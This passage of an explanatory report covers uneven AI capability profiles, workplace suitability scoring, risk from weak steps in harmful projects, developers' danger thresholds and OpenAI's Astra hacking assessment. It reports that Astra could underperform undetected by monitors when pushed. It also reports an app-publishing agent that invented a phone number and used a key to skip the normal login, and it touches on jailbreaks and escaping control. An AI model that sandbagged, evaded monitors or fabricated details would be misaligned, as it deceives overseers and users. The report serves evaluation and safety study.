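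After 16 questions, the program predicted a model's scores on 112 held-out tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6. When the program also took the length of questions into account, it needed 22,000 tokens to reach an error of 7 points, instead of 141,000.

With 16 questions, multidimensional IRT was barely better overall than ordinary one-dimensional IRT. It predicted scores better on MATH but worse on SQuAD, a reading test. With 128 questions, it had the lower error on every task. One factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance in these data, so a few answers are enough to estimate a model's general level, but it takes many more to learn how its particular abilities differ from that level.

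The WILD test is easier than ADeLe's in one respect. The held-out tasks were new to the ten models being predicted, but the other 55 models had already taken them, so the program could use their results to estimate how hard each question was. It could not have predicted scores on a test that no model had taken. Krumdick and colleagues also used mostly short tasks with clear answers and left reasoning models out of the main analysis. A small check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no obvious loss of accuracy when the model reasoned at length.

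### Matching systems to jobs

Employers can use profiles to find out which work a system can take over. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) adapted ADeLe's approach for this purpose. The researchers started with 18 abilities relevant to ordinary work and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate how much of each ability 19,535 benchmark questions required. They dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings differed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight because questions that required one often required others too.

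To combine the abilities, they used a soft minimum, which can behave like either kind of model or something in between. For each ability that a task needs, the margin m is the system's ability minus the task's demand. With two abilities, and leaving out a constant that the researchers add, the formula is:

z = −(1/τ) × ln((e^−τm₁ + e^−τm₂) / 2), and P = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

When τ is close to zero, z is the average of the two margins, so strengths make up for weaknesses. As τ grows, z approaches the smaller margin and only the weakest skill counts. Systems H and J, with the same abilities and the same maths problem as before, show the effect:

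| τ | H (margins 3 and −2) | J (margins 0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 21% | 62% |
| 2 | 16% | 62% |
| Very large | 12% | 62% |

J's chance never changes, because it has no weak skill to hold it back. H's depends almost entirely on τ.

Prunty and colleagues set τ to 1 after an experiment with 20 imaginary systems with known abilities. They simulated each system's answers and checked how well the method recovered its abilities. Averaged over the eight abilities, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.79 with τ at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.85 at 2. They chose 1 because it gave the highest correlation for the worst-recovered ability. However, they used the same formula to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the experiment shows which value makes profiles easiest to recover, not whether real tasks combine skills in this way. They leave that question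 to later work.

The experiment also showed that a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses is much easier to measure than its overall level. When the method fitted a separate constant for each system, it recovered the pattern well (a correlation of 0.92) but hardly recovered the overall level (0.12). Using one constant for all the systems raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98.

The researchers then profiled six real systems from Google and OpenAI, none of them among today's leaders. All six were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects. This pattern is plausible, but part of it may come from the scales. Level 4 on one scale isn't necessarily as hard as level 4 on another, so comparing two systems on one ability is safer than comparing two abilities in one system. The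 estimates for the three weakest abilities were also the hardest to separate from the others.

Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work to find out what their jobs require. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the abilities it needs. The researchers combined these answers with the systems' profiles to score how suitable each system is for 18 activities.

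Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities. Most activities drew on largely the same abilities, so the order of the systems hardly changed between them. The clearest exceptions were social activities, such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini ranked highest of the four weaker systems. The scores rank systems but don't show how likely a system is to do the work properly, because employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work demands.

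### When a profile is worth the extra assumptions

An employer who only wanted to pick the best of those six systems could have used a single number and made the same choice for every activity. An evaluator should hesitate to estimate four abilities from about six scores per system, as in the four-axis index. Thousands of individual answers per system, as in ADeLe, can support a profile.

A profile is most useful when a single number would put the systems in the wrong order. This happens when people and AI share a scale, as the scores on GPQA and ARC-AGI show, or when a job depends heavily on a skill in which a system is much better or worse than its general level suggests. The evaluator can check whether the profile helps much by comparing its predictions for held-back tasks with those of the single number, as Zhu did.

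The rule for combining abilities needs a separate test, because benchmark totals may not show which rule is right. The evaluator can choose tasks that clearly need both a strong skill and a weak one, and count the successes. On 50 problems like the one with the diagram, H should solve about 31 under the averaging rule and about 11 under the soft minimum with τ at 1. Chance would rarely move either count by more than seven. If H solves 12, the evaluator shouldn't assume that its strong maths makes up for its weak diagram reading on work that needs both.

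## Judging danger from an uneven profile

A system may be excellent at most of the skills a harmful project needs and poor at one. The evaluator then has to ask how easily someone could replace the weak skill. *The Shape of AI* says that a system is "only as functional as its worst components", but people often replace bad components, so one weak skill may not make the system safe.

### When a weak step protects

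Suppose a harmful project has five steps, and a system's chances of completing them are 95%, 90%, 90%, 20% and 95%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the whole project is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.95, or about 15%. The table shows how changing one thing affects that figure.

| Change | Whole project succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The four strong steps become perfect | 20% |
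| A person or tool raises the weak step to 90% | 66% |
| The system finds a way around the weak step that works half the time | 37% |
| The system gets ten independent tries at the weak step | 65% |
| Ten tries, but half of all failures end the project | 24% |
| Ten tries, but the weak step is impossible on half of all targets | 36% |

Improving the weak step more than quadruples the chance of success, while improving the strong steps barely changes it. An evaluator who watches only the average could miss this, because the average chance per step rises only from 78% to 92%.

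Ten tries help a system almost as much as a competent helper does, if the system notices each failure and can undo it. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests that the consequences of errors explain many of the gaps between where AI agents work well and where they don't. Agents that research a topic are more useful than agents that shop, because a shopping agent takes real actions, and mistakes in those have serious consequences. Hacking involves both kinds of work. An attacker can test a break-in on a private copy of a program as often as they like, but a failed attempt on a live network may set off an alarm.

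The tries also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes a Gemini model that was selling merchandise online and reported that the shop's "publish" button didn't work. The button worked, but the model couldn't click accurately and didn't detect its misses. The same fault would probably have made the next ten clicks miss too. In the last row of the table, the system succeeds 40% of the time on half of the targets and never on the others, so its average is still 20%, but ten tries help much less.

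The steps may not be independent. If careless targets are easy at every step and careful ones are hard at every step, the chance of completing all five on the first try could be as high as 20%. It can't be higher, because the project can't succeed more often than its weakest step.

Even a 15% chance of success is reassuring only if there is a single target. Someone who tries the same project on 20 separate targets has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

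### Adding a person's skills to the system's

If the danger is misuse, the evaluator needs to consider the user's skill profile as well as the system's. Here is the same project with a user who is poor at most steps but good at the fourth.

| Step | System alone | Person alone | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 90% | 90% |
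| 5 | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Whole project | 15% | 2% | 66% |

Neither is very dangerous alone, but together they succeed two times in three, assuming they divide the work well. People don't always do this, and the consultants in the 2023 field experiment did worse with AI than without it on a task outside the AI's abilities.

The system's weakness does reduce the danger from people who share it. If the person managed the fourth step only 30% of the time, the pair would succeed 22% of the time. Suppose that step is laboratory work. Toner, whose husband is a chemist, describes experiments that involve building a part, finding out why it doesn't work and building another, and doubts that an AI without hands-on experience would help much. A system with that weakness is less dangerous when a novice uses it, but a trained chemist may not need its help at that step.

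### The dispute over whether valleys protect

Morris and colleagues give arguments on both sides. On the reassuring side, a very jagged system may be a specialist that can't carry out complex plans across several fields by itself. It depends on people to fill the gaps, and those people are likely to supervise it, so it arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than a smooth system. Large-scale harm also rarely depends on one narrow skill. Planning a biological attack, for instance, takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge. And if a system's weakest skills are poor enough, even great strengths may have little effect on society, because almost any serious project requires some memory and planning.

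This argument is strongest when the people involved mean well. Each person the system needs can ask questions, refuse or raise the alarm. Toner makes a related point about "centaurs", teams of people and AI that outperform either alone. If centaurs remain important, that is probably good news for AI control, a family of methods for constraining and monitoring AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

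The opposing argument is that a criminal who fills a system's gaps isn't supervising it in any useful sense. A weakness can also make a strength more dangerous. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that is good at hacking but poor at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its safety rules. They also describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman skill in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to foresee the consequences of its actions.

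Spikes may also be enough in AI research. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that found engineering to be a major bottleneck in the field. If it is, a system that excels at coding could speed up research considerably while people still supply the ideas, and faster research might then remove the system's other weaknesses.

Toner expects AI to stay uneven for some time. The talk addressed people who expect AI to become good at everything soon, but it also warned against assuming that continued unevenness means little will change. People will find ways to compensate for many of AI's weaknesses, and a great deal may depend on which abilities arrive first. If AI becomes good at attacking computer networks before it becomes good at defending them, it matters little that it would eventually do both well. Toner therefore wants people to work hard on defensive uses now, instead of waiting for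 AI to improve at everything.

The two sides are mostly right about different dangers. A serious weakness makes a system less likely to complete a harmful project alone, but it offers little protection against a capable person misusing the system's strengths. The first protection is also incomplete, because the system may get the missing skill from another model or from a person it has deceived.

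Morris and colleagues also argue that a rising floor is a warning sign of new spikes, because specialised skills develop more easily on top of broad competence. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that models with higher general scores tend to be better at most things. But they don't test it, and they call for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks. Even if they are right, a floor that isn't rising doesn't rule out new spikes, because developers can create one through targeted training without raising the floor. And if the floor is defined as the lowest score in the profile, a system that can't count fingers will have a floor near zero however good it gets at hacking. Evaluators should at least restrict the floor to skills that matter for the danger in question.

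How long a weakness will last also matters. Toner expects slower progress where success is hard to check, where the necessary background is hard to put into a prompt, where someone is trying to trick the system, and where the work is physical. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a particular weakness to last, but they don't guarantee it, as the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

### Where developers set their thresholds

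Leading AI developers publish frameworks that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond when a model reaches them. These frameworks have become a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The table lists some thresholds from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July and from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The last column shows how much human help each threshold allows for.

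| Developer | Danger | What the model can do | Who fills its gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help someone make and use one | People with basic technical training |
| Anthropic | New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace scarce, world-leading specialists | A well-funded team |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost | Nobody |
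| OpenAI | Known biological or chemical threats (High) | Give meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | A novice with relevant basic training |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement (High) | Match the effect of giving every researcher a strong engineering assistant | OpenAI's researchers |
| OpenAI | Hacking (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | Nobody |

A weakness in some other skill is little reassurance in the rows where people help the system, but it matters much more in the rows where the system has to manage every step itself.

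OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

Neither company has a threshold for generality. Anthropic comes closest, because its threshold for automated research can also be met if AI's aggregate capabilities start improving twice as fast. The new pace must be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and automation must plausibly have caused much of the change. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by about 81, the equivalent of two normal years.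 This criterion measures how fast capabilities grow, not how broad they are, and tests for such accelerations can easily give false alarms.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause a High-level threat, without human direction and while successfully deceiving people where the plan requires it. A model can't do that unless its skills work together. But OpenAI treats this ability as a subject for research and has set no level at which it counts as dangerous. It also officially lets its staff use the reassuring argument about valleys, that a model won't cause severe harm on its own because it can't act autonomously.

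Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind include Google's framework among those that focus on spikes in areas such as hacking and weapons. They want developers to track the general floor too. Tracking it seems useful as an early warning, but would be a poor replacement for thresholds on specific dangers, because two systems with the same general score can have very different strengths.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

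In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, met its Critical threshold for hacking. After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). That was enough to trigger stricter controls. OpenAI isolated the environments in which it tested Astra, monitored everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements.

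These precautions took considerable time and computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, prompted by the Astra results and the July attack on Hugging Face. Monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the activity it covered. OpenAI also said it would revise its framework.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests,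 it took over a computer through a well-protected browser, and went from an ordinary user's access to full control on a well-protected operating system.

The threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, but the expert-led examples that OpenAI describes cover only one browser and one operating system, so the conclusion goes a little beyond the published evidence. OpenAI was still right to accept it, since it would have been strange to wait for Astra to break into many more systems before taking precautions. OpenAI also didn't need to know about Astra's weaker skills, because a system that has completed an attack from start to finish wasn't stopped by its weaknesses.

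OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with additional safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Reaching the threshold therefore led to restrictions but did not prevent the model's release.

### Testing whether skills combine

Evaluators can learn much more from watching a system attempt a whole project than from multiplying its scores on separate steps. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend doing this with long, messy tasks in real settings. The evaluators run only a few tasks, help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and read the records closely instead of relying on a score.

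For their first trial, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the work around the coding, such as handling security certificates, writing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and dealing with its reviewers. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own virtual Mac, an email account and developer accounts. The researchers told it that this was a test and not to ask for help unnecessarily. They also did two practice runs, which stopped before submission.

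The agent built a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People stepped in five times. Four interventions were unavoidable because Apple's rules required a person or the software running the agent crashed. The fifth came when the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. After asking for help, it found a digital key in the expected folder and used it to keep checking the review without completing the normal login.

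This is a small, harmless example of both ways around a weak step. The agent was bad at keeping track of things over a long task, but a brief exchange with a person was enough for it to resume work, and it then took a different approach. An evaluator who had tested memory separately might have given it a low score and expected the project to fail.

The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through, without being asked, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3. If checking cost almost nothing, someone could build and submit 40 such apps for $1,000. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple about the risk of mass submissions four weeks before they published their findings.

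The records also showed problems that a pass result alone would have hidden. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the login details. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its App Store screenshot had visible formatting errors, so approval was a weak test of quality.

One success shows that the agent can do the task, but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed in a single trial. The app was also very simple, and Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the trial didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such trials are hard to repeat exactly and can't be used to rank models, because chance may affect the results more than the difference between two agents does. It can also be hard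 to separate the agent's work from its helpers'. The researchers had to judge, for instance, whether the software crash counted against the agent.

Other trials show that skills don't always combine so well. Toner describes a small shop that an earlier Claude model ran for Anthropic's staff. The model stocked and priced goods and talked to customers, but it hesitated over an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sometimes gave customers a payment address that didn't exist. In their survey of such trials, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents work steadily through long coding projects but are unreliable at operating a computer by sight, where the tasks they can manage are 10 to 100 times shorter than in text. Someone planning a harmful project would try to keep as much of it in text as possible, so an evaluator testing whether the project would work should do the same.

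### Ruling a danger in or out

One success at a whole project is strong evidence of danger, once the evaluator has checked for leaked answers and unrecorded human help. Showing that a danger is absent is much harder. Anthropic (2026) discussed Opus 4.6, the model behind the iPhone app, in its log of policy changes in February. It acknowledged that showing a model was below its threshold for automated research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

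A failed test is also weaker evidence if the model might have failed on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms when nobody tells it to, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. But evaluators can no longer assume that a monitor would detect deliberate underperformance.

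The evaluator therefore needs a margin for ability that the tests didn't bring out, but there is no established figure for its size. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model without stronger safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. The policy also once called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but in 2024 Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound but doesn't say how far above it the true ability might be.

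A fixed number of percentage points is a bad margin, because small errors matter most near zero. Suppose the weak step in the five-step project succeeds 2% of the time in tests. With ten independent tries, the whole project's success rate is 13%. If the step's true success rate is 10%, the project's rises to 48%.

A better method is to take the highest success rate consistent with the test results, add the largest gain that any change of setup has produced on similar tasks, and recalculate the chance that the whole project succeeds. For example, 150 failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of about 2%. If a better scaffold once added 8 points on similar tasks, the evaluator should assume 10%. With ten tries, the project's chance of success is again 48%, so even 150 straight failures don't rule out the danger. If half of all failures would end the project, the chance drops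 to 13%. Before the tests, the evaluator should decide what chance is low enough, based on how much harm the project could do.

This method is only as good as the setups the evaluator has tried. If the setup is as restrictive as the one in Meta's hacking tests, where the score later rose by 95 points, the evaluator should improve it before calculating a margin.

The table applies these rules to four common questions. If the evidence fits neither middle column, the evaluator should assume the danger is present until better tests answer the question, as OpenAI did with Astra on 7 August.

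| Question | What rules the danger in | What would rule it out | Margin to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person misuse one of the system's strengths? | People with a realistic attacker's skills do much better with the system than without it | Testers with more skill and time than the attacker gain no meaningful help | Assume the person can do every other step well, and add the largest gain from any change of setup |
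| Can the system complete the project alone? | One genuine success from start to finish, on a realistic target or a harmless equivalent | At least one step fails on every known route, even with tools, other models and repeated tries | Use the highest success rate the results allow, add the largest gain from any change of setup, and recalculate the whole project |
| Will a weak skill go on protecting people? | A new model, tool or helper already does the step reliably | Scores stay low after fine-tuning and stop rising with more computation, and no available helper can do the step | Count on the protection only until the next model or major new tool, then test again |
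| Is it safe to let people download the model? | Fine-tuning or a better scaffold brings out the dangerous ability | The model stays far below the danger level after fine-tuning with the best available methods | Keep the widest margin of all, because methods will improve and nobody can recall the model |
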